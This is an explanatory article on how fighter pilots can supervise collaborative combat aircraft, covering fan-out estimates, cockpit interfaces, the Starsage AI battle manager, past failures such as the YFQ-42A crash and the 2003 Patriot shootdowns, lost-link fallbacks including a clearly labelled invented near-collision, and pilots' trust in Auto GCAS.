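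Taking over too early can be worse than not taking over. If the software has rolled the jet upside down to pull away from an opponent, a pilot who takes the controls and pulls without checking the altitude may fly into the ground. A prompt could direct the pilot's attention sooner. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) reports an experiment with 25 military students in which cues improved decisions, but the cues appeared only after a change had gone unseen for three seconds. That delay would use up most of the 3.9 seconds available here.

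### How many aircraft can one pilot direct?

Directing CCA is usually less urgent than taking over a dogfight, but each extra aircraft needs a share of the pilot's attention. Researchers in robotics have a simple way to estimate how many machines one person can handle, which they call fan-out. It uses two measurements:

- **Neglect time** is how long a machine can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level.
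- **Interaction time** is how long a person takes, on average, to put it back on track.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used neglect time as a measure of a robot's autonomy. The usual formula, from Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, is:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a CCA can manage alone for 40 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, one pilot can supervise 40 ÷ 10 + 1 = 5 aircraft. After giving the first aircraft its orders, the pilot has 40 seconds before it needs attention again, which is enough time to attend to four others.

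This is a best case. *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007) points out that the formula assumes that the machines ask for help one at a time, and that the operator responds at once and always attends to the right one. The paper describes a more realistic version that adds waiting time to interaction time. An aircraft may wait because the pilot is busy with another or hasn't noticed that it needs help. If it waits six seconds on average, fan-out falls to 40 ÷ (10 + 6) + 1 = 3.5, or three aircraft in practice.

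The same formula shows how long each CCA would have to manage alone at the ratios air forces have discussed. Military Times' *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen* (2026) reports that the current US plan pairs two CCAs with each fighter, and that tests suggest pilots may be able to command more. Past proposals ranged from three to eight per fighter.

| CCA per pilot | Neglect time needed, with no waiting | Neglect time needed, with 6 seconds of waiting |
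|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 seconds | 16 seconds |
| 3 | 20 seconds | 32 seconds |
| 5 | 40 seconds | 64 seconds |
| 8 | 70 seconds | 112 seconds |

Supervising two or three aircraft looks feasible for one pilot if each aircraft can hold a patrol by itself. With eight, each would have to go nearly two minutes without the pilot's attention, and a jet at 450 knots covers about 26 kilometres in that time. That could be acceptable on a quiet patrol but unworkable in a fight, where a plan may last only a few seconds.

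The table is also optimistic because it assumes that directing CCA is the pilot's only job. A fighter pilot also has to fly, search for threats and talk on the radio. If those tasks take half the pilot's time, a rough adjustment is to halve the fan-out. The example's 3.5 then becomes 1.75, so the pilot could properly direct only one CCA.

The aircraft may also all need orders at once, a problem that averages don't show. If an enemy missile battery switches on and eight CCA each need 10 seconds of attention, the last one waits 70 seconds, compared with 20 seconds if there are three. The pilot can reduce the danger by attending to the most threatened aircraft first, if they can tell which one that is. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, warn that reaching a high-priority task too late can be catastrophic in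 time-critical work.

Trust also affects how many aircraft a pilot can direct. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguishes between how long a robot can manage alone and how long the person thinks it can. In its study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could handle. The more people misjudged a robot's ability, the further the number they handled fell below the number possible. In the earlier example, a pilot who thinks a CCA needs checking every 20 seconds, when it could manage 40, can direct three aircraft instead of five. A pilot who thinks it can manage 80 seconds will leave it performing badly for the last 40.

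Tests so far don't show which ratio is realistic. Hodges reported that the pilots at Eglin each controlled two drones. In a simulator, Navy F-35 pilots used tablets to direct several CCA at once and attack targets with them (Fletcher, 2026, *Navy F-35 pilots train to wield drones with touchscreen tablets*). These tests show that a pilot can give orders to more than one aircraft. To judge whether a pilot can supervise them, testers would need to publish how long each aircraft waited for the pilot and how many errors the pilot missed.

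### Tablets, helmets and too much data

Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior US Air Force acquisition official, told a conference on 1 December 2026 that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected", Trevithick reported. Cropsey said the amount of information was already overwhelming operators, and that choosing where to point, what to shoot and where to go should be largely intuitive in combat. His model was the mobile phone, which is extremely complex inside but simple to use.

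That is a good aim for giving orders, but a less reliable one for supervision. A simple display leaves out most of the system's information, so its designers must decide in advance what the pilot won't see. If a display combines data from three sensors into a single symbol for an enemy aircraft, the pilot can understand it at once but may not know that one sensor's data conflicted with the rest. Phone users can accept missing details because those details rarely concern an immediate threat to their lives.

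For now, pilots usually give orders on a touchscreen tablet, like the one the F-22 pilot used to direct an MQ-20. *Autonodyne's Bashi tablet aids F-35 to MQ-20 remote command demo* (Singsit, June 2026) reports a similar demonstration involving an F-35. Lockheed Martin's *Owning the Skies with Integrated Air Dominance* says a pilot can use the company's tablet to direct several drones from a single-seat fighter.

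People who build these systems have doubts about tablets, though. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* quotes Michael Atwood of General Atomics, who flew in a jet with a tablet. He found it "really hard to fly the airplane", let alone use its weapons, while thinking about where another aircraft was and what it would do next. John Clark, who then led Lockheed's advanced projects division, said a touchscreen may be the fastest way to start experimenting but may not be the final answer.

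In July 2026, BAE Systems unveiled a rival prototype helmet called Project Intuity. It projects information onto the visor, tracks where the pilot's head is pointing and plays sounds that seem to come from a particular direction. BAE says the visor has twice the display area of current helmets, and that the helmet could later include eye tracking. BAE has not linked the helmet to a particular aircraft programme or said when it might enter service, according to Military Times.

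A visor could spare the pilot from looking down and perhaps save the second or two of refocusing. A sound from the left might direct the pilot's attention to the correct aircraft sooner. But neither would do much to shorten the nine seconds spent understanding and deciding. A larger display also gives designers more room to add clutter. A fair comparison with a tablet would measure how quickly pilots notice a CCA's mistake as well as how quickly they give it an order.

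### Taking directions from an AI battle manager

Another way to reduce the load is to have software interpret the data and tell the pilot what matters. Human air battle managers already do this for fighter pilots, watching radar and other feeds and directing the pilots by radio. One manager usually supports several pilots, so a pilot may have to wait for an answer.

In August 2025, the US Air Force and Navy tested an AI battle manager called Starsage with pilots of F-16s, F/A-18s and F-35s. Fox News reports in *Fighter pilots take directions from AI in Pentagon’s groundbreaking test* that the pilots checked in with Starsage, which compared their reports with the day's orders and a simulated sensor feed. It announced that enough aircraft were airborne for the mission to go ahead. Later, when pilots asked about threats, it reported a single group of five enemy aircraft. A human battle manager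 monitored each scenario and was available to pilots on request.

The word "directions" overstates the test, because the published examples are mostly information, but information can influence a pilot as strongly as an order. If Starsage reported one group of enemy aircraft when there were two, a pilot might turn to face the first and expose themselves to the second. The sensor feed was simulated and the published account doesn't include an error rate, so the test is weak evidence about how often this would happen in combat.

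Shubhi Mishra, who runs Raft, which makes Starsage, said that the system cuts decision time from minutes to seconds and gives each pilot their own assistant. Semafor's *US fighter pilots try taking directions from AI for the first time* (2025) noted that this speed risks removing strategic judgement. Whether it does depends largely on how long a person needs to check the AI's answer.

Air Force trials with battle managers on the ground give some idea of whether pilots could keep up with AI. In a 2025 trial, software took about eight seconds to produce ten plans for attacking a target, while people took 16 minutes to produce three, according to TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Some of the software's plans were unworkable. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, whose team ran the trial, gave the example of choosing a heat-seeking weapon on a cloudy day. If a person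 needed 30 seconds to check each plan, checking all ten would take five minutes. That is still much faster than working without the software, but checking would take up nearly all of that time.

The next trial had better results. Henley (2026) reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that software produced plans in under a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were workable. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans were workable. Comparing the best tool with typical human performance favours the software, and the simulation did not fully include weather. Still, the results undermine the assumption that the human's plan is the safe fallback.

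The results are less reassuring for a pilot who has no time to check the plans. If each plan independently has a 97% chance of being workable, the chance that at least one of ten is unworkable is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. A battle manager with five minutes can look for an unworkable plan, but a pilot with ten seconds would do better with one plan and a short warning about what could make it fail.

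### Would giving goals solve the problem?

Defenders of CCA can reply that much of this worry comes from assuming that the pilot directs each maneuver. Telling an aircraft when to turn would soon use up a pilot's attention, but the pilot can instead give it a goal and leave the turning to the software. The F-22 pilot in the October 2026 flight gave orders in the form of goals, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*.

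In a 2024 Lockheed test, a battle manager in the back seat of an L-39 jet used a touchscreen to direct two L-29 jets flown by AI. According to Aerospace Testing International, a typical order was "Hawk One engage adversary number two". The AI then flew the aircraft and fired simulated missiles. Lockheed deliberately kept to single commands, and its programme manager said that the way people send orders to the AI is still "crawling". The battle manager could also concentrate on giving orders because he was in the back seat, an advantage that an F-22 pilot won't have.

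The fan-out formula supports the defenders' reply. Suppose giving goals raises neglect time from 40 to 90 seconds and cuts interaction time from 10 to 6 seconds. If waiting time stays at six seconds, fan-out rises from 3.5 to 90 ÷ (6 + 6) + 1 = 8.5, which would suggest that one pilot could supervise eight CCA.

However, giving drones goals also makes errors harder to spot. If a pilot orders a drone to fly due east and it turns north, the pilot can see the error at once. If the order was to engage adversary number two, a turn north is as ambiguous as the early turn in the patrol example, and the pilot may have to wait to interpret it. If this raises the average waiting time from 6 seconds to 20, fan-out drops to 90 ÷ (6 + 20) + 1, or about 4.5, which removes much of the gain. The pilot also learns of each error later.

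A pilot could give the CCA a goal, much as a wingman has agreed duties, and set limits such as an altitude block, a line it must not cross and a time by which it must report. The pilot, or a simple alarm, would then watch for a broken limit, so the pilot would not have to interpret every turn.

Limits won't catch a CCA that chases the wrong target while staying inside its area. To reveal that kind of mistake, the aircraft could repeat the order before acting on it, as pilots do with air traffic controllers. If the pilot ordered it to engage number two and it replied "engaging number three", the pilot would need only a second or two to hear the mistake. A pilot who must also authorise the shot would have another chance to catch it. At 40 kilometres, the pilot would usually have time to correct the order, provided they were listening and the radio link was working.

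## What happens when something goes wrong at high speed?

To correct a CCA, a pilot has to know that something is wrong and get a command to the aircraft in time. Some failures keep the pilot from noticing the problem, and others keep commands from reaching the aircraft. The table groups these failures by where they arise and gives rough response times for jets flying at about 450 knots.

| Where it goes wrong | What the pilot might see | Time to respond |
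|---|---|---|
| Sensing: the software mistakes one thing for another | A clear symbol for the wrong thing, such as a friendly jet marked as a missile | Up to a minute at long range |
| Action: the software flies a bad manoeuvre | A jet turning, climbing or diving for no obvious reason | Under 10 seconds in formation |
| Orders: the pilot means one thing and the software does another | A smooth, sensible-looking manoeuvre towards the wrong place | Seconds or minutes, depending on distance |
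| Control: two people disagree about who is directing the aircraft | No response to an order, or a response to someone else's | Until somebody asks |
| Lost link: the data connection fails | A warning, or a symbol that stops moving | A few seconds before the aircraft starts its fallback |
| Enemy interference | With jamming, a lost link; with deception, possibly nothing | Unknown, because the pilot may not realise it has begun |

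### A crash caused by an autopilot

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in the California desert. The crash destroyed the aircraft but injured no one. The Air Force and the manufacturer reviewed the crash together and found that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026).

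An autopilot needs those figures to work out how far to move the control surfaces. If it has the balance wrong, it may raise the nose much too far or not far enough. The figures also change during a mission as the aircraft burns fuel and releases missiles, so a correct calculation at take-off isn't enough.

General Atomics' president blamed the fault on a newly designed, high-performance autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026). That autopilot is part of the flight layer. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) notes that it is separate from the mission software, the "AI pilot". There is no evidence so far that a learned policy was to blame, so the crash gives little reason to trust or distrust learned policies.

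It does show that the layer meant to keep the aircraft controllable can fail. A pilot flying alongside would have seen the jet pitch or roll without an order, and a new order might not have helped, because orders go to the layer above. If the jet had turned straight towards the pilot from a kilometre away, the pilot would have had about four seconds to get clear. Col. Helfrich said in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026) that CCA won't have to use the same airfields as crewed jets, which could keep pilots away from them at least during take-off.

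General Atomics corrected the software, and flights resumed after about six weeks. Helfrich called this "failing forward", which is a reasonable attitude to an uncrewed test flight, but no check before the flight had detected the fault.

### A drone shot down by its own side

Russia's S-70 Okhotnik is a fighter-sized drone designed to work with the crewed Su-57. On 5 October 2024, one came down near Kostyantynivka in eastern Ukraine, about 20 km from the front line. The Aviationist's *Insane Videos Show The Moment A Russian S-70 UCAV Is Shot Down* (2024) describes footage of two vapour trails and a streak of smoke that leaves the rear aircraft and hits the one ahead.

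RAND's *Putin's Drone Strategy Shows the Cracks in Russia's War Machine* (2024) concludes that Russia shot the drone down after it flew uncontrolled into Ukrainian territory. Other accounts broadly agree, but it is unclear why the drone went out of control. Unnamed Russian officials blamed a malfunction during a test flight, according to Jennings in *Shootdown reveals Russian ‘stealth drone' operating over Ukraine*. BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* reported that analysts thought Ukrainian jamming was a possible cause and that neither government had commented officially. Jennings could not confirm from the video that the other aircraft was an Su-57.

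The wreckage included part of a glide bomb, which suggests a combat mission. The BBC said Russia may have been testing the drone in combat conditions, which would fit both the bomb and the officials' account. But there isn't enough public evidence to tell whether the S-70 failed because of a bad manoeuvre, a lost link or enemy interference.

The accompanying pilot may have been trying to restore contact before someone decided to destroy the drone. At 450 knots, an aircraft covers 20 km in less than 90 seconds, so the pilot may not have had long to try. A Ukrainian aviation expert also suggested to the BBC that the fighter was relaying the drone's signal from a ground base, which would make the fighter part of the link that failed.

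If the S-70 had an automatic fallback, it didn't keep the drone out of enemy territory. Shooting the drone down worked only because an armed pilot was close behind it and free to fire. A pilot directing four CCA in a fight couldn't count on being in that position.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft. The Patriot system used programmed rules rather than learned policies to classify what its radar detected, but its crews had to decide quickly whether to believe a machine, as CCA pilots may also have to do.

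Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A symbol on a Patriot crew's radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, was coming straight at them. The crew used the identification friend or foe (IFF) system to send an electronic challenge, which friendly aircraft should answer automatically. They got no reply and fired a missile, which killed both people aboard the Tornado.

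The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). They followed their self-defence rules. Their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and it had focused more on generic threats than on false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

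The inquiry found several contributory factors:

- The classification rules covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. They were so broad that a descending Tornado fitted them.
- The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning.
- The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft were using.
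- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to reach headquarters through another battery and couldn't see the wider air picture.
- Planners hadn't taken the Patriots' positions into account when choosing the Tornado's route.

A minute is far longer than a pilot would have in close formation. But the crew had almost nothing to check the symbol against, and the one check they made reinforced the mistake, because an aircraft with a broken IFF doesn't reply, and neither does an enemy missile. Extra time helps a pilot most when they also have a second source of information that can fail independently of the first.

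On 2 April, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over southern Iraq and killed the pilot, who had seen the missile and tried to dodge it. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* also describes an American F-16 attacking a Patriot battery. Commanders then barred crews from using the launchers' fully automatic modes and told pilots to use the unencrypted IFF. After the Tornado inquiry, the head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended checking every aircraft's IFF after take-off and fitting a cockpit warning for every way it could fail.

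The same approach would suit CCA. If a pilot's display marks a friendly jet as hostile, the pilot needs to know which sensors support that label and whether any of them has failed.

### Orders with two meanings

An aircraft can also follow an order exactly as its software recorded it and still do the wrong thing. For example, a lead flying north might tell a CCA to stay on the right, meaning the right-hand side of the lead's jet whichever way the jet is pointing. The software stores the order as "stay to the east", which is the same side while the lead flies north. When the lead turns to fly south, the CCA stays to the east, which is now the lead's left. If the lead believes that side is empty, they may turn left into the CCA.

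Reading back the order wouldn't expose this error, because both sides would use the word "right". The CCA would have to report what it was going to do, such as "holding one kilometre east". Lt. Col. Jensen told the Air & Space Forces Association that messages already pass both ways between the pilot's tablet and the mission software, so that pilots can check whether an aircraft is following their commands. Pilots will catch more mistakes if the reply describes the result as well as the order.

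It can also become unclear who controls a CCA, because no one person will direct it throughout its flight. Jensen expects that potentially dozens of people will interact with each one. Suppose each CCA is handed over 30 times in a day, and each handover has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaving both people believing that the other is in charge. The chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3%. If 100 CCA fly that day, it would happen to about three.

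Confusion over who controls a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) may do no harm on a quiet patrol, but it can be deadly if two people see the CCA drifting towards another jet and each waits for the other to act. Pilots in two-seat aircraft avoid this by saying aloud who has control and waiting for an answer. A CCA could do much the same by obeying its old controller until the new one accepts, and by showing both who is in control.

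### When the link drops

When an ordinary uncrewed aircraft loses contact, it follows fixed, pre-approved actions, as a CCA test pilot noted in War on the Rocks, so people know in advance what it will do. If a learned policy chooses the response, they can't assume they know. No US service appears to have published a lost-link procedure for CCA.

Each obvious fallback is safe in some situations and dangerous in others. Flying straight ahead is predictable but could take the aircraft into enemy territory or across the lead's path. Circling in place keeps it nearby, but other aircraft may need the space. Flying home takes it out of the fight and may send it across other formations. Continuing with the last order can still be useful, but nobody can stop the aircraft if that order was a mistake.

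An enemy may also cut contact deliberately. If CCA always go home when they lose contact, jamming alone can remove them from a fight. A less predictable fallback would be harder to exploit but also harder for the lead to plan around. A reasonable compromise is for planners to choose a different fallback for each mission and tell every friendly crew, but not to let the software improvise one near other aircraft.

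Short gaps in information need a different response from long ones. *Integrated Guidance and Control of a Mother-Child UAV-UGV System for Cooperative Missions* (2026) gives an example from much smaller drones, one of which has to dock with its carrier. The software bridges a short gap by predicting where the carrier is. If the gap lasts too long, the drone abandons the docking but keeps flying stably.

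Predictions of a turning fighter's position quickly become unreliable. Suppose the lead flies at 230 metres per second and turns at six degrees per second. If the CCA's software assumes that the lead is still flying straight, its estimate of the lead's position will be off by 12 metres after one second, 108 metres after three and about 430 metres after six. A CCA in close formation could therefore rely on prediction for a second or so, but would soon need its own sensors or more space.

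The limits on weapons are clearer. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that CCA will not use weapons autonomously and that a person must decide on every release. A CCA that has lost contact should therefore not fire. Designers still have to decide how long a pilot's approval remains valid if the link fails before the missile leaves.

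Deception could be worse than jamming because the link may seem to work perfectly. Suppose a CCA keeps 1,000 metres from the lead by comparing satellite positions, and an enemy's false signal shifts the CCA's estimate of its own position by five metres every second. After three minutes the estimate is wrong by 900 metres. If the error brings the jets closer together, they are only 100 metres apart while the display still shows 1,000. The lead would discover the problem only by looking outside or using a sensor that doesn't depend on satellites. If both jets receive the same false signal, the errors may cancel out.

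### An invented incident

This incident is invented, but the distances follow from simple geometry. A lead and a CCA are flying north at the same height and at 230 metres per second. The CCA is 1,000 metres to the right of the lead and 300 metres behind, so they are about 1,040 metres apart. They begin a 90-degree right turn together, at six degrees per second. As long as both keep turning in the same way, the distance between them doesn't change.

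The CCA's designers gave it a sensible-looking fallback for a lost link. It waits two seconds for the link to return, then flies towards a meeting point in the west. Nobody told the lead that this could interrupt a turn.

| Time | What the CCA does | What the lead does | Distance apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Begins the right turn | Begins the same turn | 1,040 m |
| 1 second | Loses the link, but keeps turning | Notices nothing | 1,040 m |
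| 3 seconds | Starts turning left, towards the meeting point | Keeps turning right | 1,040 m |
| 5 seconds | Continues left | Is looking at the radar picture | 950 m |
| 7 seconds | Continues left | Looks up and sees the CCA closer than expected | 660 m |
| 9 seconds | Continues left | Realises that their paths cross | 210 m |
| 9.7 seconds | Crosses the lead's path | Has no time to turn away | 25 m |

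With the aircraft 25 metres apart, small differences in speed or timing would decide whether they collided. Each aircraft flew its own plan correctly, and the only fault was a broken link. The lead pilot had less than seven seconds to react once the fallback began, about half the time the FAA allows for a surprised pilot to avoid a collision.

A simple warning might also come too late. Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2024), in *Loyal Wingman Assessment*, propose two signs of collision risk for simulated air combat: a distance of less than half a nautical mile (926 metres), and a short time to collision, calculated by dividing the distance by the closing speed. Four seconds into this incident, that calculation gives about 21 seconds because the jets have only just begun to converge, but they are actually less than six seconds from their closest point. The distance limit would trigger a little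 more than five seconds into the incident, leaving the lead about four and a half seconds before that point.

Several changes could have prevented the near-collision, but some are more dependable than others.

| Change | Closest distance | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 m | Luck |
| An alarm sounds, and the lead stops turning three seconds after the link fails | 210 m | The lead hearing it and reacting at once |
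| The CCA flies 300 metres lower | About 300 m | Both aircraft keeping their heights |
| The CCA starts 3,000 metres to the right | 640 m | Partly luck |
| The CCA finishes the turn before leaving | 1,040 m | Both sides knowing and following the same plan |

Agreeing on the fallback in advance works best here because it doesn't require the lead to notice anything. The CCA completes the turn, holds the new heading for an agreed time, moves to an empty altitude block and only then leaves for the meeting point.

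Extra distance gives the lead more time, but it doesn't guarantee the jets will miss. The lead now has about 12 seconds between the start of the fallback and the closest point. If the CCA had also started about 940 metres behind, the two would have come within about 35 metres again. A height difference is more dependable if both aircraft keep to it, but a jet can easily lose height in a hard turn.

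The alarm is of limited help because the CCA is still turning across the lead's path. It would help more if the lead had practised a response, such as rolling level and climbing. Better still, the CCA could report its current fallback in every acknowledgement. A lead who saw "if link lost, turn west" before the turn could have changed that fallback.

Even the agreed fallback can fail if the lead changes the plan. If the lead tightens the turn to dodge a missile, a CCA that is still finishing the original turn will be too close. The lead therefore also needs an alarm and a rule to treat the space on the CCA's side as occupied until the CCA has left.

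### Keeping uncrewed jets clear of crewed ones

Col. Derek Brannon, who directs the Marine Corps' aviation planning group, said in 2025 that the services had a lot to learn just to fly a CCA next to an F-35 without "hitting each other", TWZ reported. Most existing sense-and-avoid systems are designed for controlled airspace, where aircraft manoeuvre much less than in combat.

The X-62A dogfights are weaker evidence of safe separation than they may seem, because the two jets exchanged data directly throughout. If jets rely on exchanging their positions to stay apart, losing the link removes that protection just as it triggers the fallback. They need another way to detect each other and limits that work without the link, which separate collision-avoidance software should handle.

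Crews who never give a CCA an order are also at risk. Jensen described a strike force of 150 aircraft with some autonomous jets in their own block of airspace. Those jets have to stay in their block, and in training they must also fly home without entering someone else's. That flight is harder if a CCA loses its link, because controllers can't redirect it around a formation that has moved.

In November 2026, the Hivemind software flew several Collaborative Combat Aircraft in formation and carried out long-range air combat tactics, which *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) describes as a first. This is progress in coordinating uncrewed jets with each other. Coordinating with a crewed jet is harder because the software can't receive the pilot's next turn in advance unless the pilot enters it.

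One simple precaution is to keep the aircraft far apart. Lt. Cmdr. Jbeily told TWZ that CCA may be dozens or even hundreds of miles from the pilots they work with. Brig. Gen. David Epperson, who commands the US Air Force Warfare Center, warned on Jensen's panel against treating them as a "welded wingman" in a normal fighter formation. Distance greatly reduces the risk of a CCA hitting the lead, though CCA still have to cross other crews' airspace on the way out and back. Distance also gives an enemy more chance to jam the link, and the lead can't see what a CCA is doing. Flying apart still seems better for most tasks, because a pilot has more time to deal with a missing CCA than with one turning towards the cockpit.

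### How often do people make the same mistakes?

Human pilots collide and misidentify friends too, so a CCA doesn't have to be perfect to be an acceptable partner. On 1 March 2026, three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait during Iranian attacks. CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake. All six crew members ejected safely.

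A pilot may have made the mistake. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) covered reports that a crewed Kuwaiti fighter had fired. Air Data News noted that neither military had confirmed which weapon was involved and both were still investigating. *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) reported that three Iranian pilots later claimed their attack had caused the confusion, but they were speaking on Iranian state television.

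In December 2024, a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea after misidentifying it as a Houthi missile. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) cites that case and estimates that friendly fire causes up to 20% of wartime casualties. That figure covers all kinds of fighting, so it doesn't measure how often pilots mistake friendly jets for enemies.

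These cases show that people make serious errors, but they do not show that CCA would make fewer. To compare the two, air forces need to know how often each could have made such an error. For misidentification, they should count how many friendly aircraft people and CCA each assessed and how many they labelled hostile, with similar sensors, jamming and time to decide. For collisions, they should count hours flown near other aircraft, separating routine flights from combat practice. They should also record each software version and every case in which a person stepped in to prevent an accident.

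Collisions alone would be too rare to show quickly whether CCA are as safe as crewed jets. Suppose crewed jets have one collision in every 50,000 hours of close formation flying, and CCA have none in 3,000 hours. By the same rule as for flight tests, the CCA's rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 hours, which is 50 times the rate for crewed jets. CCA would need about 150,000 hours without a collision to show that they were at least as safe.

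Near misses would provide evidence much sooner. If crewed jets have one every 500 hours and CCA had the same rate, testers would expect six in 3,000 hours of CCA flight, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in 400. But both groups need the same definition of a near miss. Half a nautical mile may be a useful warning distance for a CCA that is supposed to stay well clear, but fighter pilots often fly closer than that on purpose. A better measure would count unplanned approaches, including those where someone turned away just in time.

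The comparison should also count deaths. A collision between two single-seat crewed jets endangers two pilots, but a collision between a CCA and one of those jets endangers only one. A CCA may also take a risk that would otherwise fall to a human wingman. So CCA could collide more often than human wingmen and still leave fewer pilots dead.

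## Can independent safety limits make an unpredictable system safe to fly with?

A pilot with seven seconds to avoid an uncrewed jet needs an automatic system that can step in faster than a person. F-16s already have a system like this, Auto GCAS, which pulls the jet up when it is about to hit the ground. Engineers now want to put similar limits on learned policies. Pilots still couldn't predict what the software would do, but they could rule out some actions.

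### A rescue at the last moment

Auto GCAS continuously calculates the path the jet would follow if it began a 5 g pull-up immediately. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system predicts this path from navigation data and the aircraft's performance, then compares it with a digital terrain map. The system starts the pull-up only when the predicted path touches the terrain, according to Air Force Reserve Command, and the pilot can override it.

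An incident in Alaska in June 2020 shows the margins involved. An F-22 pilot became disoriented, and the jet was at 4,520 feet and 800 mph with its nose 42 degrees below the horizon, according to EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’*. It was losing about 785 feet per second, which put it less than six seconds from sea level. The jet came out of its dive at 1,730 feet, after losing 2,790 feet. The F-22 has a different version of the system from the F-16, but simple geometry gives a similar figure of about 2,700 feet for a steady 5 g pull out of that dive.

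The system acts late on purpose, because its designers ranked not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions. It must not pull up while a competent pilot still has control of the situation. To find that point, the designers had pilots fly towards terrain, pull up when they reached the limit of their own comfort, and rate their anxiety. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain that this produced a window of time, which the team called the nuisance budget. The window opens when a pilot would no longer find a rescue annoying and closes when the hardest possible pull-up would only just clear the ground. Earlier systems used height above the ground, which is a poorer guide because a fast dive uses up the same height sooner.

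### Thirteen pilots

Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that two F-16 pilots died this way in the last two months of 2014, just as the Air Force was starting to install an anti-crash system. On 2 December 2026, a Lockheed Martin executive credited the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. Hobbs and Li gave the same figures in 2023, so either there have been no F-16 saves since then or the count is out of date.

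Deciding what counts as a save also takes judgement. The Air Force Safety Center counts three F-22 saves, while Lockheed Martin counts only the one in Alaska as definite, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet*. A count of saves doesn't include the times when the system should have acted and didn't. The system's designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crashes in the historical record, so they expected to miss a few.

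Some of the system's limits come from its design. It relies on GPS and a stored terrain database, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) notes, so a false position could make it check the aircraft's path against the wrong terrain. Even so, its record is good enough that other operators want it. F-35s have carried it since 2019, Israel is about to install it on F-16s, and the US Navy will begin fitting it to Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

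### How pilots came to trust it

Pilots at first put up "fierce resistance" to the system, which had been in development since at least 1983, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides on aviation safety. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that freedom from false alarms mattered most to them. The pilots also valued the system's reliability in tests, a rescue that resembled what they would have flown themselves, and two arrows on the head-up display that move toward each other as a rescue approaches.

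Test pilots know the engineers and see the data, so their trust may not be typical. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises a larger study of ordinary F-16 pilots between 2015 and 2018.

| Year of study | Pilots surveyed | Pilots interviewed | Trust in Auto GCAS | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Varied widely, moderate at best | About 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
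| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high almost everywhere | About 34% |

The activation rate appears to be the share of pilots who had experienced the system taking over. In the first year pilots knew little about it, and some units flew with it turned off. The turning point was a video of the system rescuing a student who had passed out in a hard turn. Pilots also practised with a related function that lets them trigger the recovery themselves, so they were familiar with the manoeuvre before they needed it.

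The number of responses fell each year, and pilots who disliked the system may have been the most likely to stop answering. But the rise in trust is probably real. It came as the system made more saves and engineers used pilots' complaints to improve it, which is when calibrated trust should rise.

Lyons found that pilots' trust in the system recovered after many early errors, contrary to the prediction that a single mistake would make them switch it off. Recovery depended on whether pilots knew the cause of an error and had technical information about it. That is encouraging for a system with readable rules, but engineers may be unable to explain an odd turn by a learned policy.

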